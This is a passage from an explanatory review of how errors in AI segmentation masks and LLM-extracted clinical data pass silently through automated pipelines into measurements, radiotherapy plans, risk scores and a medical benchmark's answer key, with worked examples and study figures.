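# Auditing automated clinical pipelines that use AI outputs without case-by-case human review

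## What changes when software, not a clinician, reads an AI's output?

Hospitals and medical researchers use AI models to outline organs on scans, pull diagnoses out of written notes and label patient records. In the simplest arrangement, a clinician looks at the output and decides what to do. In an automated pipeline, another program uses the output to compute a measurement, fill in a database field or put a patient on a list.

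Suppose a patient has a magnetic resonance scan of the heart. A segmentation model, which assigns each pixel of an image to a structure, marks the pixels that belong to the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. The marked pixels form a mask. A second program uses masks from two moments of the heartbeat to compute the ejection fraction, the percentage of the chamber's blood that leaves it with each beat. A third program compares that percentage with a drug trial's limit to decide whether to list the patient as a candidate. If one mask misses part of the chamber and nobody looks at it, the ejection fraction will be wrong and the trial list may be too, but a dashboard will still show that all the day's jobs finished without an error code.

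The mask is an *artifact*, an AI output stored as a data object that other software reads. Extracted diagnoses and labels are also artifacts. The program that computes the ejection fraction is a *downstream consumer*, software that computes or decides something from an artifact. *Per-case review* means that a person checks each artifact before anything uses it. The incomplete mask is a *silent error* because it is wrong but well-formed and triggers no warning, so downstream consumers process it as usual. A crash would have been less serious because someone would have been notified.

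Software can do some checking itself. A *predicate* is a named yes-or-no test on an artifact, such as "the volume lies in the expected range". A *gate* is a program that applies the predicates and then accepts the artifact, rejects it or sends it to a person. A *false accept* is a wrong artifact that the gate lets through, and a *false reject* is a sound one that it stops.

### What a human reader adds

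Some errors that are obvious in an image can't be seen in the number calculated from it. *Opportunistic computed tomography assessment of bone, muscle, and adipose tissue* (Liu and Ge, 2026) reviews programs that measure bone, muscle and fat on CT scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. Its checklist for a human reviewer includes the wrong vertebral level, organ tissue inside the muscle outline, missing muscle groups, an incomplete field of view and distortion from metal. A radiologist who opens the image will notice most of these quickly. A program that multiplies the number of marked pixels by the size of a pixel will produce an area despite these errors, and that area may well be plausible.

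Context is harder still to replace, because the conclusion can be wrong even when the AI's output is correct. In one study that Liu and Ge cite, the average density of muscle on CT was 40.0 Hounsfield units (the scale for how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays) before contrast dye was injected and 51.5 units in a later phase of the same kind of examination, although the muscle itself had not changed. A radiologist can see that the patient received contrast, but software that compares the density with a fixed cutoff can put the same patient in a different category unless someone gives it the contrast phase and writes a rule for using it.

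A clinician can also refuse a case by sending the scan back, writing "not assessable" or phoning the ward. Software refuses only in situations that a programmer anticipated, though it does so reliably in those. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs AI models on heart angiograms, the X-ray videos of the coronary arteries, at the Montreal Heart Institute. Of 607 jobs in June and July 2026, 92 failed, all because the study held no images of the type that the model needed. The platform rejected these jobs before the model ran, and its worklist shows a reason for any model that did not run. This check is useful, but no check could have compared the model's ejection fraction with an echocardiogram (the usual ultrasound measurement) that the patient had not yet had.

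Human readers can miss errors too. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) follows Scout, a tool at Duke University's hospitals in which a large language model (LLM) searches and summarises one patient's record. In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a discharge-summary task found that the model occasionally misread descriptions of drug doses and added them up incorrectly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical documentation could spot the error. The clinicians caught it before clinical deployment, and the team changed the task so that the model copies medication information word for word and does no dose arithmetic. A less experienced reader might have missed the error, and software that fills in a dose field from the model's output would have accepted the total.

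### Average accuracy and the single artifact

Developers commonly describe a segmentation model by its Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's mask A and a reference mask B that an expert drew:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The score runs from 0, where the masks share no pixels, to 1, where they are identical. If two masks have 100 pixels each and share 80 of them, the score is 0.8.

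Yes-or-no outputs need other measures. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of true cases among everyone screened, and it strongly affects how many of the flagged patients are true cases. For example, if 20 of 600 charts are true cases (a prevalence of 3.3%), a screen with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 18 of the 20 cases and 29 of the 580 non-cases, so most of the patients it flags are not cases. The screen still classifies 94.8% of the charts correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 96.7% correctly.

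All of these figures describe a collection. An average Dice score of 0.90 over a hundred scans can mean that every mask scores 0.90, or that 95 masks score 0.94 and five score 0.14, which makes those five useless. The downstream software receives one mask at a time and cannot tell from the average whether that mask is good. Nor can anyone compute the new mask's Dice score, because the expert's reference exists only for the test set. In *Automated quality control in image segmentation*, Robinson, Valindria and colleagues (2019) studied heart scans from UK Biobank, a large British population study. They judged that the quality of each case matters more than average performance, and they built a method to estimate it without a reference.

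Recent LLM tools show the same spread. Stanford's ChatEHR gives an LLM a patient's whole record. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) estimated that its summaries contained a mean of 2.33 unsupported claims each, based on 719 summaries from autumn 2025. Half of the summaries had one such claim or none, so some must have had considerably more than the mean.

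Average accuracy also changes with the setting. *Digital Registrar* (2026) tests a research pipeline that extracts cancer data from pathology reports. The pipeline matched the expert answer on 92.0% of fields, averaged over field types, in 893 reports from the developers' own institution, and on 77.5% in 242 outside reports. Part of the drop occurred because the outside reports lacked information for some fields; without those fields, the figure rises to 88.0%. For an output that nobody has examined, the average is still the best guess if the output comes from the same kind of source as the test set, but it cannot show which outputs are good and which are bad.

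### Where nobody looks

In population imaging, people don't review every case because there are too many scans. Robinson and colleagues called visual inspection of every segmentation infeasible at large scale. They did check the results for 7,250 scans by hand to test their method, so "infeasible" here means too slow and expensive to do routinely. Their models date from 2019 and are now outdated, but there is still a shortage of human readers.

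Body-composition measurement from CT has been run at a larger scale. The biggest study that Liu and Ge discuss ran automated bone measurement on 538,946 CT examinations from 283,499 patients. The researchers checked a sample of the measurement sites and found more than 99% agreement. Even an error rate of half a percent would affect about 2,700 examinations. That study was research, but when one group brought automated bone measurement into an early clinical screening programme, the interpreting radiologist verified the values before they went into the report. Exception-based review is a middle option, in which a person looks closely only at results that carry a warning flag or an implausible value. This saves most of the labour but leaves unflagged silent errors undetected.

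Cancer registries, which collect standard data on every new case in a region, do not yet appear to use automated extraction at scale without human review. American registries take in over 1.9 million new cases a year and, according to *Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports*, still depend heavily on trained staff who abstract the reports by hand, supported by automated tools. *The role of artificial intelligence in advancing population-based cancer registration* reports that registries have applied deep-learning extraction in pilot studies, and *Automated data collection in cancer care* finds that some European registries have not fully developed their automation.

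The clearest evidence of routine use comes from hospitals. *ChatEHR*, a web page from Stanford's Shah Lab last updated in August 2026, reports that 60% of the platform's usage is through programming interfaces that automate repetitive tasks and 40% is through the window where clinicians type questions. One automation screens 600 charts to find between 10 and 40 patients who may be eligible for inpatient hospice care, saving staff 18 to 20 hours of reading a day. Clinicians then see the patients it flags. By design, no one reads the remaining 560 or more charts in each batch for this purpose.

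The quality figures are lopsided in the same way. Shah and colleagues report that 81% of clinicians' feedback on the hospice automation was positive, meaning that the clinician agreed a flagged patient might be suitable. Such feedback can reveal wrong flags but not missed patients, so it can't be used to calculate sensitivity. Another automation, which screens patients for transfer to a less intensive unit, avoids manual review of about 120 charts a day. It has no such performance figure because it went live before Stanford collected the feedback consistently. Stanford does build a labelled test set for each new automation and reruns it when the underlying model changes. This is a sensible safeguard, but the result is again an average.

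The Montreal system is the closest to the heart-scan chain. One of its models estimates the ejection fraction directly from the angiogram video, without an intermediate mask. It runs on every angiogram, and a worklist uses the result to flag patients for an early echocardiogram. The models processed 413 studies in under seven weeks, or roughly 260 a month. By the end of six months of use, clinicians were consulting a model result in about 110 procedures a month. These counts suggest that clinicians open about half of the results, but the comparison is rough because the counts may not cover the same weeks and some studies produced no result. Kadoury and colleagues also report ratings on 14.9% of the returned reports, but rating was voluntary, so this is not a review rate. They warn that the 78.1% approval rate is not an unbiased estimate of accuracy, because clinicians looked at flagged and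 discordant cases more often than at the rest.

Trial screening has also entered routine care. *The Daily Dose* (2026) describes an LLM system in a radiation oncology practice that summarises records and identifies clinical trials for patients. The primary outcomes were user ratings (3.89 out of 5 for usability and satisfaction), which don't measure how often the system suggested the right trials. Hospitals have therefore deployed the parts of the opening example, but in different places and usually with a clinician involved. The full pipeline, from mask to trial list with no person at any step, is an extrapolation from those parts.

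Other systems require users to review AI outputs, but it is hard to know what that review involves. In its training video for the ChatEHR window, Stanford stresses that users must verify outputs before basing decisions on them. At Duke, clinicians who save a personal prompt for reuse must validate the output each time they use it. Users had saved 752 prompts and run them 15,322 times, and only two prompts had gone through approval for the whole health system. Neither hospital measured how often or how carefully users check the outputs.

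Some of this checking may be cursory. Shah and colleagues name automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without scrutiny, as a risk. Their estimate of the tool's value assumes that each query saves ten minutes of searching the chart, and a user who went back to the chart to confirm every statement would lose much of that time. Scout makes checking easier by linking each claim to the note or data point behind it, but it is not yet known whether people follow the links.

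### Finding out what happened, and judging whether it was right

*Traceability* means being able to find out what happened. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, quotes the international standard for software life cycles, which treats it as the degree to which one can show that separate items, such as a requirement and the test that verifies it, are connected. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it more concretely for AI systems, as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. In the heart example, an investigator could trace the name on the trial list back to the ejection fraction, then to the mask, and then to the scan and the model version.

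*Auditability* means that an outsider can judge whether what happened was right. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it as the capacity of a system to undergo independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards, and includes traceability as a component. The paper distinguishes auditability from explainability. An auditor needs documentation, logs and a standard to judge by, while an explanation of the model's inner workings is helpful but not required. To audit the mask, an auditor needs the original scan, someone competent to outline a ventricle, and an agreed limit on how far the mask may deviate from that person's outline.

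*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead uses "auditability" for both abilities when it discusses AI agents that carry out long chains of actions on their own. It requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct an agent's decisions and to verify them. In practice, people may be able to do one but not the other, as a software engineering case described by Azarang shows. A company's delivery pipeline had an evaluation suite and a gate that could block a release. The pipeline approved a release on the strength of fourteen evidence records, but in all fourteen the field that should have identified the tested system was empty. The pipeline's own checks missed this, and it was detected only by an outside tool that read the published records. This is a single case in a preprint, but the same problem could easily occur in a hospital, where a log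 might hold a row for every mask, each marked "passed", and no field to show which version of the mask the gate had tested.

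## How does an error in a segmentation reach a measurement or a treatment plan?

A mask becomes a measurement through simple arithmetic. A scan is a stack of slices, and each pixel in a slice stands for a small box of tissue, a voxel. The volume of an organ is

volume = number of marked voxels × volume of one voxel

If a voxel measures 1 mm by 1 mm by 10 mm, it holds 0.01 mL, so a mask of 13,000 voxels has a volume of 130 mL. The ejection fraction is calculated from the left ventricle's end-diastolic volume (EDV), when the chamber is fullest, and its end-systolic volume (ESV), when it has finished contracting.

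ejection fraction = (EDV − ESV) / EDV

A patient with an EDV of 200 mL and an ESV of 130 mL has an ejection fraction of 70 / 200, or 35%. If the segmentation model leaves a slice of 1,200 voxels, or 12 mL, out of the end-systolic mask, the measured ESV falls to 118 mL and the program computes an ejection fraction of 82 / 200, or 41%. The faulty mask still has a Dice score of 2 × 118 / (118 + 130), or about 0.95, which would look good in most evaluations.

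The error of six percentage points matters for this patient because it crosses two clinical thresholds. Cardiologists commonly call an ejection fraction of 40% or less "reduced", and 35% or less is a usual criterion for considering an implantable defibrillator, a device that stops dangerous heart rhythms with a shock. The error moves the patient from 35%, which meets both criteria, to 41%, which meets neither. In a patient with an ESV of 80 mL, the same missing slice turns 60% into 66%, which probably doesn't change the treatment. A study that reports the average error would give both patients' errors equal weight.

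The direction of the error depends on which mask is faulty. If the 12 mL are missing only from the end-diastolic mask, the ejection fraction is 58 / 188, or 31%. If they are missing from both masks, it is 70 / 188, or 37%, because the two errors partly cancel. A model that stops one slice short in every mask therefore gets every volume wrong, but it distorts the ejection fraction less than a model that stops short only occasionally.

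Gates, Celaya and colleagues (2022), in *An efficient magnetic resonance image data quality screening dashboard*, measured how visible flaws in a mask relate to errors in tumour volume, using a segmentation model that is now old. One reader graded the automatic tumour masks of 1,380 brain cancer patients, and the researchers compared the volumes with reference measurements from earlier studies. The typical error (root mean square) in total tumour volume was 12.2 cm³ for masks that looked acceptable, 20.5 cm³ for those with minor flaws and 27.4 cm³ for failed ones. For the part of the tumour that takes up contrast dye, the error was 9.3 cm³ both for acceptable masks and for those with minor flaws. A visible flaw can therefore affect one measurement but not another, and a mask that looks acceptable may still give an inaccurate volume.

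### Measurements that need more than a volume

A ragged mask has fairly little effect on a volume measurement, because a few extra voxels add little to the total. Many other measurements need several geometric steps after the mask, and each step can fail. To measure the width of the aorta, for example, a program may turn the mask into a surface, find the vessel's centreline, cut the vessel at right angles to it and measure the cut. A small spur on the mask hardly changes the vessel's volume, but it can pull the centreline sideways and tilt the cut. A tilted cut through a cylinder is an ellipse whose long axis equals the true diameter divided by the cosine of the tilt. If the program reports the longest width, a tilt of 25° makes a 50 mm aorta measure 55 mm, which is a common threshold for considering repair of an abdominal aneurysm in men.

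Measurements based on landmarks are just as sensitive to small errors. Software that measures the curve of the spine on an X-ray finds the corners of particular vertebrae and draws lines through them. On a vertebral surface 40 mm long, a corner that is 4 mm out of place tilts the line by almost 6°.

*Artificial Intelligence Versus Manual Measurement of Spinopelvic Sagittal Parameters* (Jiménez Méndez, Gallo Tafur and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies that compared AI measurements of the spine and pelvis with clinicians' measurements. One important quantity is the difference between pelvic incidence, an angle that depends on the shape of the pelvis, and lumbar lordosis, the angle of the lower back's inward curve. Surgeons use a difference of more than 10° as a threshold when they classify a deformity and plan its correction.

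The share of patients with at least one failed measurement ranged from 0% to 76.2% across studies. The highest figure comes from Almahozi and colleagues' test of a commercial program, in which 16 of 21 patients had a failure. Only 39 of the 189 individual measurements (20.6%) failed, but each patient had nine measurements, so most patients were affected. Other studies counted failures differently. Lang and colleagues reported complete segmentation in 45 of 100 test cases, and Cho and colleagues reported that their 2020 program could not find a required vertebra in about 16% of images. Four studies reported no failures. The range reflects differences in definitions and patients as well as in software, so it does not show how often a given program will fail.

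Most of the failures in this range were also visible, because the program returned no usable value and someone had to measure by hand or drop the case. Jiménez Méndez and colleagues propose a scale with four levels: no output for the patient, some measurements missing, output that a person had to correct, and a measurement outside the acceptable error. The last is a silent error if nothing flags it. The reviewers could not say how often it occurred, because most of the studies did not report what happened to corrected or unacceptable outputs.

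Evidence suggests that silent errors occur. A 2025 program by Lee and colleagues processed all 50 test images without a failure, yet it underestimated lumbar lordosis by 3.4° to 4.3° on average. Suppose a patient has a pelvic incidence of 50° and a lordosis of 42°. The true difference is 8°, below the threshold. If the program measures the lordosis as 38°, the difference becomes 12°, above the threshold. The study's intraclass correlation, a common measure of agreement, was excellent at 0.918, but this statistic can stay high when patients differ greatly from one another, even if the errors in single patients are large enough to matter.

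Running the program again does not reveal a consistent error. The commercial program in Almahozi's test overestimated lordosis by up to 6.3°, but it gave the same results on repeated runs, with a correlation of 1.00. Metal implants also cause errors. In a 2024 study by Löchel and colleagues, two human raters still agreed almost perfectly after surgery, while the software's typical error for pelvic incidence reached 10.2°, as large as the surgical threshold.

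The review rated 11 of its 16 studies at high risk of bias, and several studies left failed cases out of their accuracy figures, which makes the software look more accurate than it was. No study followed a wrong measurement through to an operation. We infer from the size of the errors that patients would have crossed the threshold, and this inference is fairly safe.

### When the next program is another AI model

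Focal cortical dysplasia is a small malformation of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, that causes epilepsy. Early surgery can cure up to 70% of patients, but the malformation is often hard to see on a scan. MELD Graph, an open-source AI detector for it, depends on a separate program, FreeSurfer, to mark the brain's white matter and draw the inner and outer surfaces of the cortex. The detector's inputs are values such as the thickness and curvature of the cortex between those surfaces. If FreeSurfer wrongly marks part of the cortex as white matter, the malformation may no longer lie between the surfaces, and the thickness values then describe the wrong tissue.

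In *Pipeline evaluation of a state-of-the-art AI algorithm*, Esmeraldo, Chambers and colleagues (2026) ran both programs on 120 patients and 121 controls. Radiologists then inspected the surfaces by eye and counted a segmentation as faulty if it left out more than 5 mm of brain tissue or at least half of the malformation. The researchers also applied the automated quality control that the detector's developers had used, and counted the errors before and after it.

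| Detector error | Linked to faulty segmentation before quality control | Linked to faulty segmentation after quality control |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in whom the detector marked nothing | 4 of 19 | 4 of 19 |
| False marks in patients | 7 of 28 | 6 of 27 |
| False marks in controls | 14 of 88 | 10 of 82 |

Quality control removed only three people, and the detector's sensitivity rose from 68% to 69%. The procedure is meant to find scans with extreme values across whole regions of the cortex, so it can easily miss a fault in a single fold. The radiologists found such faults only by reviewing the cases one by one.

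To test whether faulty surfaces had caused the detector to miss nearby malformations, the radiologists corrected the white-matter masks by hand and ran the detector again with the same settings. It found four of six malformations that it had previously missed. (Two of the six are not in the first row of the table because the detector had marked a wrong place in those patients.) False marks decreased or disappeared in six of eight controls. This is strong evidence that the segmentation errors caused the detection errors. However, the radiologists knew where the malformations were when they made the corrections, so better automatic segmentation might not do as well. They also corrected only cases that had gone wrong, so we don't know whether similar corrections would have made some correct results wrong.

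Most of the detector's errors had causes other than segmentation. The segmentation was adequate in 15 of the 19 patients in whom the detector marked nothing. But the segmentation faults were not random. FreeSurfer relies on the contrast between grey and white matter, which the malformation tends to blur. Malformations that were easier for people to see were also more likely to be badly segmented (correlation 0.33 on the standard type of scan). The detector missed one malformation that readers had given the highest possible score for visibility.

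### From a contour to a radiation dose

In radiotherapy, a segmentation outline is called a contour. Buchner, Osuala and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy*, distinguish contours of healthy organs at risk, whose edges are largely visible on the scan, from the clinical target volume, which includes areas where doctors suspect tumour cells that no scan shows. Planning software takes both kinds of contour and searches for beam settings that give the target its prescribed dose and spare the organs. A typical search minimises a sum of penalties. For one organ, the penalty may be

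weight × average over the organ's voxels of max(0, dose − limit)²

The target has a similar penalty for voxels that receive too little dose. The contour determines which voxels each penalty covers. If the rectum contour leaves out the wall next to the prostate, a high dose to that wall adds nothing to the rectum's penalty.

The same contour then helps determine whether the plan meets its dose limits. Doctors set limits such as V60 < 20%, which means that less than 20% of an organ's volume may receive 60 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose) or more. If 15 mL of a 60 mL rectum receives at least 60 Gy, V60 is 25% and the plan fails. If the AI contour extends too far up the bowel and adds 20 mL of tissue that receives little dose, V60 becomes 15 / 80, or about 19%, and the plan passes even though the rectum receives the same dose.

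*Evaluation of a prostate SBRT planning workflow using auto‐segmentation and knowledge‐based planning* shows that whether a plan passes can depend on which contours are used to check it. The study covered 20 patients and a form of radiotherapy that uses a few large doses. At most 1 mL of the rectum was to receive 36 Gy or more, though anything under 3 mL was tolerable. The researchers built plans on AI contours of the organs. When they checked the plans on those same contours, nine met the limit, ten were tolerable and one failed. When they recalculated the same doses on the clinical contours, ten met the limit, ten were tolerable and none failed, so the one failure was a false alarm. Plans built on clinical contours from the start did slightly better, with 12 meeting the limit, but the differences in rectal dose were not statistically significant.

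If an organ's contour is missing altogether, its penalty has no voxels to act on, and there is no V60 to compare with the limit. Only general goals, such as a steep fall in dose outside the target, still give the organ some protection. Whether the software stops, warns the user or carries on depends on the product and its settings. The nearest evidence concerns organs with incomplete contours. Osipitan, Wiant and Liu, in *The implementation of knowledge‐based planning with partial OAR contours for prostate radiotherapy*, found that plans with organs contoured only within 1 cm of the target gave doses comparable to plans with full contours. Varian, which sells planning software, funded the work. The result suggests that distant parts of an organ matter little, but it does not show that a plan is safe when the missing organ lies right beside the target.

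### How much unedited contours change the dose

Recent studies of unedited AI contours are mostly reassuring about the average patient. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, compared automated plans made from edited and unedited organ contours for 20 patients and found no significant dose difference for any organ or target. The average rectal V60, for example, was 9.0% with edited contours and 9.3% with unedited ones.

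They offer two explanations. One is that the AI contours were good. The other is that their planning software starts from an AI model's prediction of the dose, which tends towards the doses in its training plans whatever the contour. The second explanation is a concern because such a planner might respond just as weakly to a patient whose anatomy really is unusual.

A non-significant difference in 20 patients does not prove that there is no difference. The penile bulb had the worst AI contours, with a mean Dice score of 0.65. On average, 46% of it received at least 50 Gy in the plans with edited contours, compared with 56% in the plans with unedited ones. Patients varied so much that even this difference was not significant. The researchers also chose only patients whose plans needed a single round of optimisation, and they did not test unedited target contours. They still advise checking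 the organ contours.

Søbstad, Sulen and colleagues (2025), in *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring*, isolated the effect of contours on measured dose by keeping each patient's treatment plan fixed and changing only the contours. They had 11 dosimetrists (specialists in planning radiation doses) contour organs in 20 patients with head and neck cancer. For the brainstem, the maximum dose differed from the reference by an average of 3.0 Gy with unedited AI contours, slightly more than the 2.5 Gy with manual ones. Because the plans were fixed, these figures exclude any harm that might result from optimising a plan around a wrong contour.

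Errors in the target contour are potentially worse, because a part of the tumour that receives too little radiation may survive. *Simulation-free cone beam CT-based online adaptive radiotherapy for metastatic spinal cord compression* tested this on six patients by making plans from unsupervised contours and checking the dose on supervised ones. Between 96.8% and 99.6% of the target volume received at least 95% of the prescribed dose, which two oncologists judged acceptable. But if a serious failure occurred in one patient in twenty, a study of six patients would miss it about three times out of four.

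The position of an error matters as well as its size. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* found that doses to the prostate and rectum were more sensitive to differences in contours than doses to the bladder and the heads of the thigh bones. People had adjusted the AI contours in that study, so it does not measure the effect of using them unedited. Overlap scores cannot reveal this sensitivity. *Clinical feasibility of atlas‐based auto‐segmentation for organ‐at‐risk contouring in head‐and‐neck radiotherapy* notes that they contain no information about dose or about where an organ lies in relation to the target.

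### Contouring without a click

Some hospitals have already automated the steps from scan to contour. *Safety and efficiency of a fully automatic workflow for auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* (Cavus, Bulens and colleagues, 2024) describes one such workflow at a Belgian hospital. A script sends each planning scan to commercial segmentation software. The description in the scan's file header determines which body-part module is used, and the contours return to the hospital's database linked to the right scan. The workflow requires no mouse clicks, whereas the manual process took 30 to 45, depending on the software.

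A team of nine staff members listed what could go wrong between the scan and the moment when the contours were ready for review. They found 11 types of failure in the manual process and three in the automatic one. Automation removed the mistake they had scored as the greatest risk, choosing the wrong set of CT images. But selecting the wrong protocol at the scanner became more serious, because the scan's header now triggers the wrong segmentation module. The team raised the severity of this mistake from 4 to 7 on a scale of 10. They thought it unlikely and easy to detect, so its overall risk score stayed low. All these scores are expert judgements, and the team did not count actual incidents.

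In that workflow, people still reviewed the contours. Planning, the next stage, is becoming automatic too. The software in *Learning the Dose Manifold* (2026) produced 30 plans, each from a CT scan, a prescription and existing contours, in a median of 15.2 minutes per plan. In a blinded comparison, all reviewers accepted 14 of 15 automated plans without edits, but only one of the 15 plans that patients had received. These results don't show what the software does with a wrong contour. A hospital that connected automatic contouring to automatic planning without a review in between could obtain a plan that meets every dose limit on contours that nobody has compared with the scan.

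## How does an error in extracted text reach a clinical score?

Many clinical scores combine a few facts about a patient, such as age, diagnoses and blood results, into a number that guides treatment. Software that calculates a score from written notes usually splits the work. A language model reads the notes and extracts a value for each fact, and ordinary code then applies the scoring rule. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, describe this design with two functions:

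xᵢ = f(note, questionᵢ)

score = g(x₁, …, xₘ)

Here f is the language model, which answers one question per fact, and g is the rule, which runs as code. Their example is LACE, a score for the risk of death or unplanned readmission after a hospital stay. A man with heart failure was admitted as an emergency (3 points), stayed four days (4 points), scored 2 on an index of other illnesses (2 points) and had visited the emergency department twice in the previous six months (2 points). His total is 11. If the model misses that the admission was an emergency, the code adds the remaining points correctly and returns 8. Hospitals commonly treat 10 or more as high risk, so he would miss any extra follow-up for high-risk patients. More thorough testing of the code would not reveal the error, because the note is not an input to the code.

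### One extra point on the stroke-risk scale

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Anticoagulants, drugs that reduce clotting, lower this risk but can cause serious bleeding, so doctors estimate the stroke risk before prescribing them. The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline uses the CHA₂DS₂-VA scale for this estimate.

| Fact about the patient | Points |
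|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 |
| Hypertension | 1 |
| Age 65 to 74 | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 2 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or similar clot | 2 |
| Vascular disease | 1 |

According to MDCalc, a reference site for medical calculators, doctors should prescribe an anticoagulant at 2 points or more. At 1 point, they should consider one with the patient, taking bleeding risk into account. Medicom's *guidelines for the management of atrial fibrillation*, a congress report, lists the advice at 2 points as class I, the strongest grade, and the advice at 1 point as the weaker class IIa. A webinar listed in the European Society of Cardiology's *General management of Atrial Fibrillation* shows that the society was still teaching this guideline in July 2026.

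A 60-year-old man with atrial fibrillation and hypertension scores 1. If his notes also say "Father has type 2 diabetes" and the model extracts diabetes as his own diagnosis, his score becomes 2, and the advice changes from "consider" an anticoagulant to "prescribe" one. This is a silent error because diabetes is common at his age and 2 is an ordinary score. If the model instead misses his hypertension, he scores 0 and will probably get no anticoagulant.

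Small error rates add up across the inputs. Age usually comes from a database field, but the other five facts often come from notes. If a model gets each of them right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right for 77% of patients (0.95⁵). Not every error changes the treatment. For example, a 78-year-old man with heart failure and an earlier stroke scores 5. Wrongly recording that he has diabetes raises his score to 6, but the advice stays the same.

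The rule also has to be current and apply where the patient is treated. According to iatroX's *atrial fibrillation*, NICE, which sets clinical guidelines in England, still uses an older scale that gives women an extra point. The latest change in NICE's *Update information*, from March 2025, concerned only links to drug guidance. For the 60-year-old man, both scales give the same score and much the same advice. A 60-year-old woman with the same conditions scores 1 on the European scale but 2 on the older one, and doctors should offer her treatment at that score. MDCalc notes that doctors should give anticoagulants to people with certain heart-muscle diseases whatever their score, so a program that extracts only the facts in the table can calculate a correct score and still give the wrong advice.

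### A right score from wrong inputs

Suppose the model makes both mistakes with the same man. It records diabetes he doesn't have and misses his hypertension, so the score is 1, which is correct. Anyone who compares the score with a doctor's will find no problem. But the database now lists him as having diabetes and no hypertension, and other programs may read those fields, for instance to pick patients for a research study. Correcting only one of the errors makes the score wrong. If someone deletes the false diabetes entry, for example, the score drops to 0.

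An error that leaves one patient's score unchanged can also make another's wrong. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, constructed a case about a 58-year-old man with atrial fibrillation, hypertension and diabetes, whose correct score is 2. They show a faulty chain of reasoning that also arrives at 2, although it infers the hypertension from a raised creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) when the diagnosis is in the note, mixes up the man's age with his weight and creatinine, skips the rule for ages 65 to 74 and merges two other rules. With a normal creatinine, the same reasoning would miss the hypertension and give a score of 1. An invented case shows only that such coincidences are possible, but a test that compares only final scores would not detect them.

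### Wrong answers in a medical benchmark

The two-stage design also produced the answer key of MedCalc-Bench, a public test of how well language models calculate medical scores. Its developers took patient notes from published case reports. GPT-3.5 matched the notes with questions for 55 calculators, GPT-4 extracted the values, and hand-written scripts computed the answers. Both GPT models are now outdated, but researchers have kept using the answers to compare and train newer models.

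Ye and colleagues audited the 1,047 answers in the test set. They gave each answer, with its note and extracted values, to five separate runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model with web search, and counted it as a likely error if at least four runs flagged it. They found 279 likely errors (26.6%), across 40 of the 55 calculators. In some cases GPT-4 had extracted the wrong value. It probably confused albumin with haemoglobin in one case, which produced a physiologically impossible value. In other cases the script was wrong. The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale (a measure of consciousness), for example, counted one component twice. Other questions had no valid answer. One required a sodium correction for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

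Next, the same model calculated every score from the note alone, without seeing the original answer. Its five runs agreed well enough on 887 answers. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5% and another 66 were "not answerable". Together, these 286 answers make up 27.3% of the test set. Ye and colleagues regard this as a minimum because the 160 answers on which the runs did not agree well enough are probably the hardest.

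However, the figure assumes that Gemini was right whenever it disagreed with the original, which physicians' checks show was not always true. In the first step, one physician on the research team agreed with all seven objections he reviewed, but he had selected them himself. Later, three physicians on the team worked out the answers to 50 of the most disputed cases, mostly without seeing either existing answer. They agreed with Gemini in 37 cases (74%) and with the original in 10 (20%). If the original was right in a fifth of all 286 disputed cases, about 229 of its answers were wrong, or 22% of the test set, not counting errors among the other 160.

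The standard for agreement was also generous. For whole-number scores below 20, a difference of one point counted as agreement, so a stroke score of 2 would have agreed with a physician's 1. The physicians also found that many cases had no single right answer. Some notes covered weeks of illness without specifying which day to score. In other cases, the answer depended on the edition of a guideline. For example, older American guidance converted a daily methadone dose above 60 mg to its morphine equivalent by multiplying it by 12, while current guidance multiplies it by 4.7. A daily dose of 70 mg therefore converts to either 840 mg or 329 mg of morphine.

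Ye and colleagues tested how wrong reference answers affect a model trained on them. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model each time its answer matches the reference. One copy learned from the original answers and the other from Gemini's. Both started at 28% accuracy on the physicians' 50 cases. The copy trained on the original answers reached 38.4% and the copy trained on Gemini's reached 51.9%, a difference of about seven cases. On the 887 recalculated answers the gap was smaller, 62.6% against 71.4%, even though this comparison favours the second copy because Gemini supplied both its training answers and most of the test answers. The experiment used one small model, and the 50 cases were the ones where the two sets of answers differed most, so one would not expect an effect much larger than 13.5 points. The direction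 of the effect is still convincing because the two training runs differed only in the answers.

Wrong reference answers also make good models look worse. Ye and colleagues tested four leading models in February 2026, which scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers and 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected ones.

### Notes that were wrong before extraction

Even a perfect extraction returns a false value if the note is wrong. Many notes now come from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft a note for the clinician to sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. Of these consultations, 57 were British, with real clinicians and actors as patients, 45 were American, and 40 were written by the researchers.

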